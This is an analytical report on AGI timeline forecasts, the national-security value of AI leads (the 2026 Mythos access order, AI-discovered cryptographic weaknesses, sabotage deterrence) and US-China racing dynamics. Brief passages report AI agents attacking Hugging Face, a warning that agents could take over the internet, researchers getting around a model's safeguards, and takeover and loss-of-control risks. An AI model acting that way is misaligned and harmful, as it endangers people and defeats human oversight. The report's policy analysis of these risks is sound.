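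Published forecasts overwhelmingly reflect what people in the West think, and nobody can work out from them whether Beijing's advisers expect AGI in 2028 or 2048. Chinese researchers rarely name a year, but that doesn't mean they expect AGI later. Lin and Yao Shunyu both described progress as gradual, and someone who expects no sudden threshold has less reason to give a date. Most Chinese laboratories also don't raise money by promising AGI soon.

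### What each forecast predicts

| Forecaster | When they gave it | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | November 2026 | AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Amodei | June 2026 | "Powerful AI", smarter than Nobel winners in most relevant fields | Likely by mid-2027 to mid-2028 if scaling continues |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder, if nobody slows down | Median mid-2028 |
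| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated Coder, if nobody slows down | Median mid-2030 |
| Negele and colleagues | December 2025 | AI that matches people at most economically useful cognitive work | Plausibly 2030 to 2040, or earlier |
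| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts on the same panel | Spring 2026 | The same | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

Two other forecasts are harder to compare with those in the table. On September 4, 2026, a reader commented on the AI Futures Project's blog that the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was February 2033, but did not give the site's definition of AGI. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combined older surveys that asked AI researchers when it would be feasible to automate all tasks or occupations, including physical work. The median answer was a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

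Some of the difference between these forecasts clearly comes from their definitions. An Automated Coder could replace every programmer at OpenAI and still be unable to run a hospital ward, so Kokotajlo's date for one should come well before any date for full automation. The older surveys covered all occupations, and their forecasts extend into the next century.

Patel and the panel disagree mostly because they expect AI to improve at different speeds outside mathematics and programming. Their definitions differ too, but Patel's standard, matching the best experts in every field, is harder to meet than the panel's, beating a 90th-percentile professional, and Patel still expects it to be met about 20 years sooner. The panel also limits the system's cost and requires that it be on sale, which might add a few years to the panel's forecast.

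Timing may also have played a part, since the panel answered before most of 2026's mathematical breakthroughs and Patel after them. But the panel probably wouldn't have moved as far as he did even if it had answered later. Over the nine months before the survey, the experts' average estimate of AI's impact by 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a scale whose top level, 10, represents something as important as the rise of humans.

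### The skeptics' case

Patel himself made one of the best arguments for a long wait in a June 2025 essay, in which he called continual learning a huge bottleneck for much the same reason Liang later gave. That October the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told him that AGI was a decade away because the remaining problems were "tractable, but they're still difficult". In November Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

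Then AI began to solve famous problems in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Patel gave the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason for his new forecast. AI made this progress without a solution to continual learning, which undermines the idea that original work requires one. If AI can also match the best AI researchers without it, those automated researchers can work on continual learning themselves.

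Mathematics may be a misleading guide to other work, however, because computers can check proofs, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. A manager who reorganizes a department, by contrast, gets only one result, a year later, and can't repeat the year to try something else. In 2026, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos as 3Blue1Brown, discussed why real-world tasks fit less neatly into training environments and how it can take a century to find out whether a conceptual breakthrough was a good one.

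Automatic tests can score much of the work in AI research, but not the choice of research direction. Progress in mathematics is therefore good evidence for Patel's claim about AI researchers, but much weaker evidence for his claim about every field by 2030.

An older version of this dispute concerns agency, the ability to pursue goals in an open-ended world. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that Erdil expected transformative AI in 30 to 35 years or more, because he thought agency was far harder than specialized skill, while his colleague Matthew Barnett expected it in 10 to 15. The person who posted the summary hadn't listened to the podcast, so the details could be wrong, but the superforecasters and Kokotajlo are divided by the same disagreement.

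A simpler objection concerns physical work. Negele and colleagues found that robots had progressed more slowly than AI for mental work, and that impressive demonstrations often relied on a person operating the robot remotely. This is a good reason to expect the automation of all jobs to take longer, but it has little bearing on most of the dates in the table, because they rest on definitions that exclude physical work.

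Slow adoption would delay AGI under some definitions more than under others. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. He predicted that self-driving cars would provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, below the experts' median of 7.3%, because companies have to deal with regulators city by city. A laboratory could have AGI in its own data center long before the economy changed, and an Automated Coder needs no customer other than the company that built it. But if businesses are slow to buy agents, laboratories will have less money for chips, which would delay the next models.

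Skeptics also point to incentives. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) calls AGI "deep hype" because its promises are so large, vague and distant that nobody can check them now, and they can keep attracting investment for years. This description fits Meta's undated "personal superintelligence" well, but it fits Legg's forecast badly, since the deadline is about a year away, and OpenAI's 2028 target only slightly better.

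In the table, Amodei and Hassabis, who run AI companies, give earlier dates than the panel, as one would expect if incentives mattered. But Erdil, whose business would benefit from excitement about automation, forecast a wait of three decades, and the AI Futures Project, which has no AI model to sell, gives dates close to the laboratories'. Incentives are a reason to discount what executives say, but the case for short timelines doesn't depend on their word.

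### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress on tests. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%, according to posts by the Forecasting Research Institute. AI reached that level in July 2025. In spring 2026, the institute's panel predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would reach about three and a half hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of just over three hours for Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

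Extending the long-run trend also gave too low a forecast. Cotra, who works at METR, calculated that the trend as of January 2026 implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but METR's measurements were reaching the limit of its tasks by May. Cotra thought her own forecasts looked much too conservative about a month after she made them.

Forecasts for the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that include the Riemann hypothesis and carry a $1 million reward each, look just as cautious. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters in August and September 2025 whether AI would solve one of the problems or substantially help to solve one. Both groups' median forecast for 2030 was about 20%. That November, Metaculus users gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next one, in response to isinlor's (2020) question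 *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*

The resolution rules partly excuse this. The panel's question counts a problem as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises the solution, which requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. A proof published in 2027 could qualify in 2029 at the earliest, and the only earlier solution took seven years to qualify. Mayland read these rules closely and still gave 40%, partly because Hassabis had said in early 2025 that DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently", and its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035. Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis, so his proof may not count there.

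Forecasts of broader change have more often been too early. Anthropic expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and that period has begun without it. *AI 2027* has been more accurate, but it also predicted faster progress than has occurred. The AI Futures Project, grading its own scenario, estimates that the world is moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. *AI 2027* was about right in predicting that Chinese models would be six months behind and that China would have 12% of the world's AI compute, but wrong in predicting that the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026.

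Treating every detail of the scenario as a prediction would be unfair. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the authors wanted it to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. The group's model predicted a superhuman coder by December 2028, while Lifland's own median was 2030, which he now considers the better forecast.

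People have therefore underestimated how soon models would reach given scores and overestimated how soon those scores would lead to other changes. Correcting only for the first mistake would move the panel's date of 2050 much closer, while correcting only for the second would push Amodei's and Hassabis's dates back. The panel's date is still decades away. Legg's forecast can be checked at the end of 2027, although people may then disagree about whether a given model counts as Minimal AGI.

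## How a lead in AGI could turn into national power

A country that built AGI first would become dominant only if it turned the technology into wealth or weapons before its rivals caught up, and those rivals would try to stop it. In 2026 American companies twice gained an early lead in capabilities that matter for national security. Anthropic's Mythos models kept their lead over China in hacking for less than seven months. Anthropic and OpenAI also found new weaknesses in cryptography, and they have not disclosed enough for outsiders to judge how long that lead will last.

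### The argument for a decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in June 2024 in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He imagines a country with billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones. If they worked on weapons, the country could make decades of military progress in a few years.

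Aschenbrenner compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and a lead of months might be enough if AI improved very quickly.

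He doesn't expect nuclear weapons to protect the weaker side. Better sensors could find its submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile. The same factories might make the leader's economy grow by tens of percent a year.

Aschenbrenner thought the United States might lose the race, because China could build power plants faster and steal American algorithms, or even a finished model. He therefore wanted the United States to lock down its laboratories and aim for a lead of about two years, so that it could use some of that time to work on safety. Once it was clearly winning, it could offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for rules against spreading superintelligence.

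His conclusion depends on three claims: that a short lead would grow as AI improved itself, that superintelligence would produce decisive weapons or wealth, and that rivals couldn't copy, steal or disrupt it in time.

### Whether a short lead would grow

A country would have to develop weapons 20 to 30 times as fast as usual to turn a one-year lead in AI into a 20-to-30-year lead in weapons. With a three-month lead, about what American companies now have on general benchmarks, it would have to develop them 80 to 120 times as fast. By comparison, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, and new models, unlike weapons, don't require factories or flight tests.

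Amdahl's law limits how much AI can speed up weapons development as well as AI research. If testing, manufacturing and training soldiers take a tenth of the time needed to field a new weapon, and AI can't shorten those steps, the whole process can't go more than 10 times as fast. Aschenbrenner expects robots to speed up these steps too, but the leading country would first have to build them.

An economic lead could grow without any new weapons. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organization RAND, models two competing economies and tracks the gaps in their AI quality, AI use and hardware. In the model, better AI attracts more use, use produces data that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. Imitation and delays in investment counteract these effects.

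A simplified version with only one gap shows why the outcome is hard to predict. Let *g*<sub>0</sub> be the size of the lead at the start, *f* the rate at which feedback widens it, and *c* the rate at which imitation closes it. After *t* years the lead is:

*g*(*t*) = *g*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>(*f* − *c*)*t*</sup>

A 10% lead grows to 27% in five years if *f* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.3, but shrinks to less than 4% if the two values are swapped. Nobody has measured either rate, and analysts would need to know both quite precisely to tell whether the lead would grow or shrink.

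Sytsma ran simulations with thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some, even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance, even without an intelligence explosion, while in others the follower caught up. Sytsma assumes that AGI can fully replace human labor, works reliably and never escapes control, so the simulations show what could happen if everything went well for the leader.

The number of months by which Chinese laboratories trail American ones has not grown steadily so far. It probably would have if feedback were already stronger than imitation. But as progress speeds up, a lag of the same number of months means a bigger difference in ability.

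### From AGI to dominance

In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes argues that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The AGI would have to do specific, valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. If it could design a better missile, but the computing power cost more than a team of engineers, the army would gain little.

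Stokes names five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power:

- Economic growth and productive capacity could rise.
- One country could gain more influence over the global information environment, for example if most of the world got its news through that country's assistants.
- AGI could provide new military capabilities. Cyberattacks would probably come first because they don't require new factories.
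- AI could be misaligned or escape human control on a large scale.
- AGI could have political consequences, such as unrest if many people lost their jobs.

Loss of control and unrest could hurt the leading country first. An AI powerful enough to defeat a foreign superpower's army would also be a serious danger to its owner.

RAND has simulated AI's economic effects from 2025 to 2045 in two scenarios: "Agent World", which represents AGI, and "Tool World", where AI remains a collection of specialized systems. It estimates that adopting agents could raise an economy's growth rate by 3.8 percentage points. After 20 years, the economy would be about twice as large as it would have been without them. That would change the ranking of the great powers, but slowly enough for rivals to respond.

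The forum post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* considers whether the leader in AGI could become dominant without attacking anyone or breaking any international norms. One argument depends on each country's growth rate being proportional to the size of its economy. If one economy starts out 50% larger than another, it will have quadrupled by the time the smaller one has doubled, making it three times as large. Under ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, it would stay 50% larger. But the post sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force, and they would have a strong reason to do so if they saw this happening.

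Aschenbrenner's claim about nuclear weapons is the hardest to accept, because a first strike has to be almost perfect. If a rival has six missile submarines and the leading country has a 95% chance of destroying each, independently of the others, there is a 26% chance that at least one survives to fire back. The leading country also couldn't rehearse the attack under real conditions, so it would have to rely on its own estimate of that 95%.

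Experts also disagree about the military effects. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues debate whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the means to cause destruction. In the second case, the country that won the race could be less safe than before.

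Daniel Remler of CNAS similarly wants Washington to measure what current Chinese models can do, not just how far behind they are, according to CNAS's *Sharper* (2026). A model that can help someone attack a power grid is dangerous even if a better American model exists.

### The restrictions on Claude Mythos

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organizations using it for cyber defense. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had to disable both models for everyone to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026),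 because it couldn't check users' nationalities in real time.

The government has not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The public knows its contents mainly from Anthropic, which had an interest in describing it as a mistake. But an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

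The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had written code to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from a capability they could already get by downloading a Chinese model.

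On June 26 the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). Four days later the government lifted the controls completely.

The lead in hacking ability lasted only a little longer than the order. At the end of June, Anthropic still described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. On September 1, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in the British government's tests, came out on October 23, four and a half months after Mythos 5 and less than seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

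Anthropic held this lead, and the government could only decide who else benefited from it. Shutting the models down did not slow Chinese developers, and it left Americans without the best defensive tool for more than two weeks. The lead mainly helped by giving selected organizations a few months to find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally good model.

The government's more lasting gain was influence over future releases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access for testing and a large allocation of computing power. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although Sam Altman objected to "the government picking the customers". By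 the end of June, the government could influence who used the best models of two leading companies that it did not own.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep messages, payments and state secrets private. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that its researchers had developed with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither threatened any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk.

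The companies handled a later set of discoveries differently, telling the US government first and consulting it about what to make public and when. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which the US government chose because they should resist quantum computers.

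The public had learned of a problem three days earlier, when the National Security Agency urged operators of sensitive American systems to switch to those standards faster. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026) that eight technology companies backed the call.

Outsiders can't calculate how long this lead has lasted because the companies give no date more precise than "recent months". It will end when a rival finds the same weaknesses or when the important systems have switched. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027. A rival could find the weaknesses before then, since two companies separately made discoveries of this kind within a short time. Anthropic warns that "American labs are not the only research labs".

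If the weaknesses ever allow practical attacks, they could remain useful to spies for much longer. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Switching to a new standard does not protect messages that have already been recorded. American agencies could exploit old recordings in the same way, though no public evidence shows that they have. By telling everyone to switch, the NSA gave up some chances to spy on future messages, probably because it valued defense more or expected others to make the same discovery.

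The American state gained more from this lead than from Mythos, because once officials have a mathematical method they can use it without the company, whereas a model is a service that a company has to run. Officials still depended on the companies to find the method and report it, since the government doesn't build frontier models itself. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security, according to Caputo and colleagues.

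### What a country that is behind might do

A country that fears falling permanently behind could copy the leader, steal from it, sabotage its work or threaten it with force. Copying through published research and distillation has so far kept Chinese laboratories within months of American ones.

Theft could shorten the gap further. Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that someone could explain the key algorithmic ideas in an hour-long call, and that with stolen weights China wouldn't have to train its own AGI. China would still need chips to run the model, and with a seventh of the compute it could run roughly a seventh as many copies. That would be a serious handicap in running an economy, but a much smaller one in a task that needs only one success, such as finding a weakness in a cipher.

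Aschenbrenner underestimated how much a shortage of chips would hold back Chinese laboratories, as it still does. He expected electricity, not chips, to limit the largest data centers, which would have favored China. The blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds his forecasts of computing and energy more convincing than his political ones, and notes that the United States loosened its export controls, which was not the security response he had expected.

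Either country could spy on the other. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. It also wants the government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from building AGI.

Alexandr Wang, Eric Schmidt and Dan Hendrycks, who opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, think threats to disable rivals' AI projects could keep the peace. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a country expects its rivals to disable any project that could give it a monopoly on superintelligence, it has less reason to start one. The best argument for this is that frontier training needs enormous data centers, which are expensive, hard to hide and easier to damage than to protect. A rival would also only need to delay the project long enough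 to catch up or negotiate.

The main difficulty is deciding when to act. Let *p* be the chance that a rival is about to gain lasting dominance, *s* the chance that sabotage would prevent it, *L* the loss from being dominated, and *C* the expected cost of the attack, including retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile only if:

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*

If sabotage has a 50% chance of working and its expected cost *C* is a fifth of the loss *L*, a government should attack only if *p* is above 40%. If Beijing put *p* at 50% while Washington, knowing its own program better, put it at 5%, Beijing would see an attack as self-defense and Washington would not expect one. If the attack risked nuclear war, *C* could be as large as *L*, in which case sabotage would never be worthwhile.

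In Sytsma's simulations, the follower gained much more from acting while the gap was small, and intervening did little good once an intelligence explosion was under way. This makes it even harder to decide when to act, because a small gap is also the weakest evidence that the rival will become dominant. A government that waited for proof would probably act too late, but acting early might start a war over a lead that would have faded anyway.

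Sabotage would destroy equipment but not knowledge, so the leading country could rebuild. It could also spread its work over more sites and hide what it was doing, which would make later agreements harder to check. Many of the data centers used for AI also serve banks, hospitals and ordinary businesses, so the damage would spread well beyond the AI project. Covert cyberattacks would be less likely than missiles to start a war, but the leading country could recover from them faster.

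CNAS (2025) urges humility about both an AGI Manhattan Project and a policy of military preemption, because nobody knows whether AGI is possible or what it would do. The possibility of sabotage probably discourages an open attempt at monopoly. But it is a poor basis for a stable peace, because it works only if both governments can recognize such an attempt and agree on how close it is to succeeding.

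### Danger before AGI or from the race itself

Kreps and colleagues also debate whether the greatest risk lies in the ambiguous period before AGI, when nobody knows who is close, or in the race itself, which gives each side a reason to hurry. The two dangers call for different precautions. Better intelligence about the rival's progress would make the ambiguous period safer, but could speed up the race if it showed that the rival was close.

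The events of 2026 are better evidence that ambiguity is dangerous. In June, American officials halted a model over a technique that, according to Anthropic, revealed nothing weaker models couldn't do. In the weeks before the December statement, rumors spread that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a problem with large consequences for encryption. Caputo and colleagues describe conflicting statements from government and industry that left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the threat was. Chinese officials, who presumably knew less, had to judge whether the United States had just gained the ability to read their messages.

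The confusion may continue after AGI arrives. CNAS divides the future into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it. It warns that these phases could blur together if AGI has no clear or observable starting point. Nuclear tests, by contrast, gave governments clear evidence of who had the bomb. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that leaders feel less urgency to control technologies whose harms are intangible, especially if controls mean giving up a national advantage. A weakened cipher is a good example, because nothing about it visibly changes.

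### What other countries stand to lose

Countries outside the rivalry could lose access, secrets and influence without anyone attacking them. The order of June 12 cut off Anthropic's customers everywhere. As Anthropic describes it, the order covered every foreign national, including citizens of allies such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute had worked with Anthropic to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A foreign hospital or bank that relied on the model would have had to find another within hours.

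European countries are particularly exposed. Negele and colleagues report that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, that its models are 6 to 12 months behind the best, and that its main sources of leverage give it limited influence. They warn that the European Union could have to choose between depending deeply on foreign AI and declining economically and strategically.

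Adopting AI faster is only a partial answer. The risks listed in *AI National Security Scenarios* include both the decline of countries that adopt AI too slowly and the gradual displacement of people from decisions in countries that adopt it too heavily. A ministry that tried to keep up by relying on a foreign AI agent for its defense planning could displace its own officials from decisions.

Chinese open-weight models offer some protection against a sudden cutoff, because a country that has downloaded one can keep running it whatever Washington or Beijing decides. But the country would still depend on foreign developers for the next version and on foreign suppliers for chips. CNAS advises the United States to offer alternatives that don't needlessly restrict other countries' choices, and after June, potential customers have good reason to ask for a written commitment to that.

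The cryptography discoveries affect almost every country, because most use the same few algorithms. According to Tsai, British officials confirmed that the problem was real but saw no immediate threat. Governments without such close ties to Washington had little more than public statements to rely on. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats the ability to replace algorithms quickly as the real measure of readiness. Poorer countries with old systems and few specialists will probably take longest to switch, so their secrets will stay exposed after the leading powers have protected their own.

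## Why the rivals race and what could make them slow down

American and Chinese laboratories have a reason to race as long as each side fears falling behind more than it fears a catastrophe. They could slow down together if both governments thought the danger was great enough and each could check what the other was doing. By December 2026 the two governments had agreed to discuss AI and to tell each other about incidents, but they had not agreed to limit anything.

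### A worked example

Suppose two rivals each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 4 points. If both race, each gets 5 points because the benefits of AI arrive sooner, but there is a chance *p* of a catastrophe in which each would lose 100 points. If only one races, it gets 8 points for winning and the other gets nothing, and both face a chance *q* of the same catastrophe.

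| Outcome | A's average payoff | *q* = 1%, *p* = 2% | *q* = 5%, *p* = 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Only A races | 8 − 100*q* | 7 | 3 |
| Only B races | −100*q* | −1 | −5 |
| Both race | 5 − 100*p* | 3 | −3 |

At the lower risks, A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 7 instead of 4 if B holds back, and 3 instead of −1 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 3 each, although each would get 4 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

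At the higher risks, if B holds back, A gets 4 by holding back too and 3 by racing. But if B races, A loses less by racing as well. With these numbers, A should therefore hold back only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that B will do the same.

The rivals also have to agree about the danger, because the less worried side determines how fast both go. If Washington believes the lower risk estimates and Beijing the higher ones, Washington races regardless, and Beijing races too because it expects this.

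The points are invented, but real arguments about racing are mostly about the same things: how much the winner gets, how likely a catastrophe is, and what the other side will do.

### Arguments for and against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) trace the case for racing to four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it alone could dominate everyone else, a country's security depends on who gains that control, and a rival is racing or will be. If all four are true, they say, governments seem to face a prisoner's dilemma like the one above. Supporters of racing can add that AGI's benefits, such as cures for diseases, are worth having early, and that safety researchers need powerful models to study.

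Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this case badly underestimates the danger. They list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe: a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, misuse by whoever controls AGI, a preventive war, a series of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to AI. These depend on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to consider the others. Five independent risks of 1% each give a 4.9% chance that at least one happens. In the example, racing alone stops being worthwhile once *q* passes 4%, so several risks that look tolerable separately can together make mutual restraint possible.

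They also argue that one country's racing makes its rival more likely to race, so a government shouldn't treat the rival's choice as fixed. This is a good objection to anyone who cites China's plans as a reason to hurry, especially since Rendall and colleagues conclude that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But it won't persuade a government that thinks the risks are small and the prize is enormous. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

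Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, attacks the size of the prize. Abiri, a law professor in China, calls the belief that countries must drop safety rules to win the "Regulation Sacrifice", and says it rests on three false promises:

- **A lasting lead.** Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
- **Faster innovation.** Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and gives the example of environmental standards, which he credits with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD.
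- **Greater security.** Abiri expects deregulation to make disinformation and biological weapons easier to produce, and eventually to lead to AGI that nobody can control.

The percentages are a poor measure, but Abiri is right that leads in AI have been short. If a short lead cuts the winner's 8 points to 6, racing alone stops being worthwhile at a 2% risk instead of 4%. The argument about innovation is weaker, because a carmaker can sell a cleaner car, but a laboratory that waits three months for safety tests may have nothing extra to sell.

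### Amodei's plan and its critics

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that AI companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar goals could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

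Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Supporters of racing cite the need for powerful models to study, but once such models exist, that need becomes a reason to slow down.

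His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
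3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei says in his essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects, because a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026), who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but asks what it means to lead. One country could have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and working AI systems. He thinks a lead matters only if it lets one side do something that the other can't counter.

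Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey China. This criticism is less convincing, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control, and that China could dominate democracies militarily even if it avoided that.

A bigger problem is that the condition leaves very little time. The American lead on general benchmarks is only about three months, but Amodei wants a year or two. The rest would have to come from a wider lead or an agreement with China. He wants both, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he calls for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

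Anthropic argues that these goals support each other, because the United States is most likely to succeed in safety talks if it keeps its advantage in computing power. That could be true if China would settle for a deal once it saw that it couldn't win. But Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act, and cites a 2025 report suggesting that China might respond by moving against Taiwan or disrupting American AI projects. So far, export controls haven't prevented talks. The two presidents discussed AI in November 2026, the same month Washington restricted China's access to rented chips.

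Amodei may also overestimate how quickly China would pull ahead if American companies slowed down. Chinese laboratories have caught up partly by imitating American models, which would help them less if those models improved more slowly. They do enough original work to keep advancing, but probably not at the same speed.

### Rivalry among American companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would compete for customers, staff and investors even if China built no AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

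American companies face much the same choice as A and B. If Anthropic alone stopped, OpenAI could take its customers and carry on. That helps explain why, in July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading laboratories, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development (The AI Daily Brief, *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down*, 2026). Critics replied that the industry was asking the government to stop work it could stop itself. Each company could stop its own work, but none could be sure that the others would follow. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar complaint in June, telling CNN "all I have is a gas pedal", according to Quartz (2026).

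The race among American companies should be easier to slow than the one with China, because a single government can make rules for all of them and punish those that break them. The companies also say they are willing to slow down. OpenAI has called for a body that could coordinate a slowdown, and Karpf reports that Altman and Musk both responded favorably to Amodei's essay.

Washington has so far chosen a voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Their commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project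 optimism and police yourselves". Such an accord may spread good habits, but a company that breaks it risks little more than embarrassment.

Amodei now wants a law to require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace of development overall.

### What competition does to safety practice

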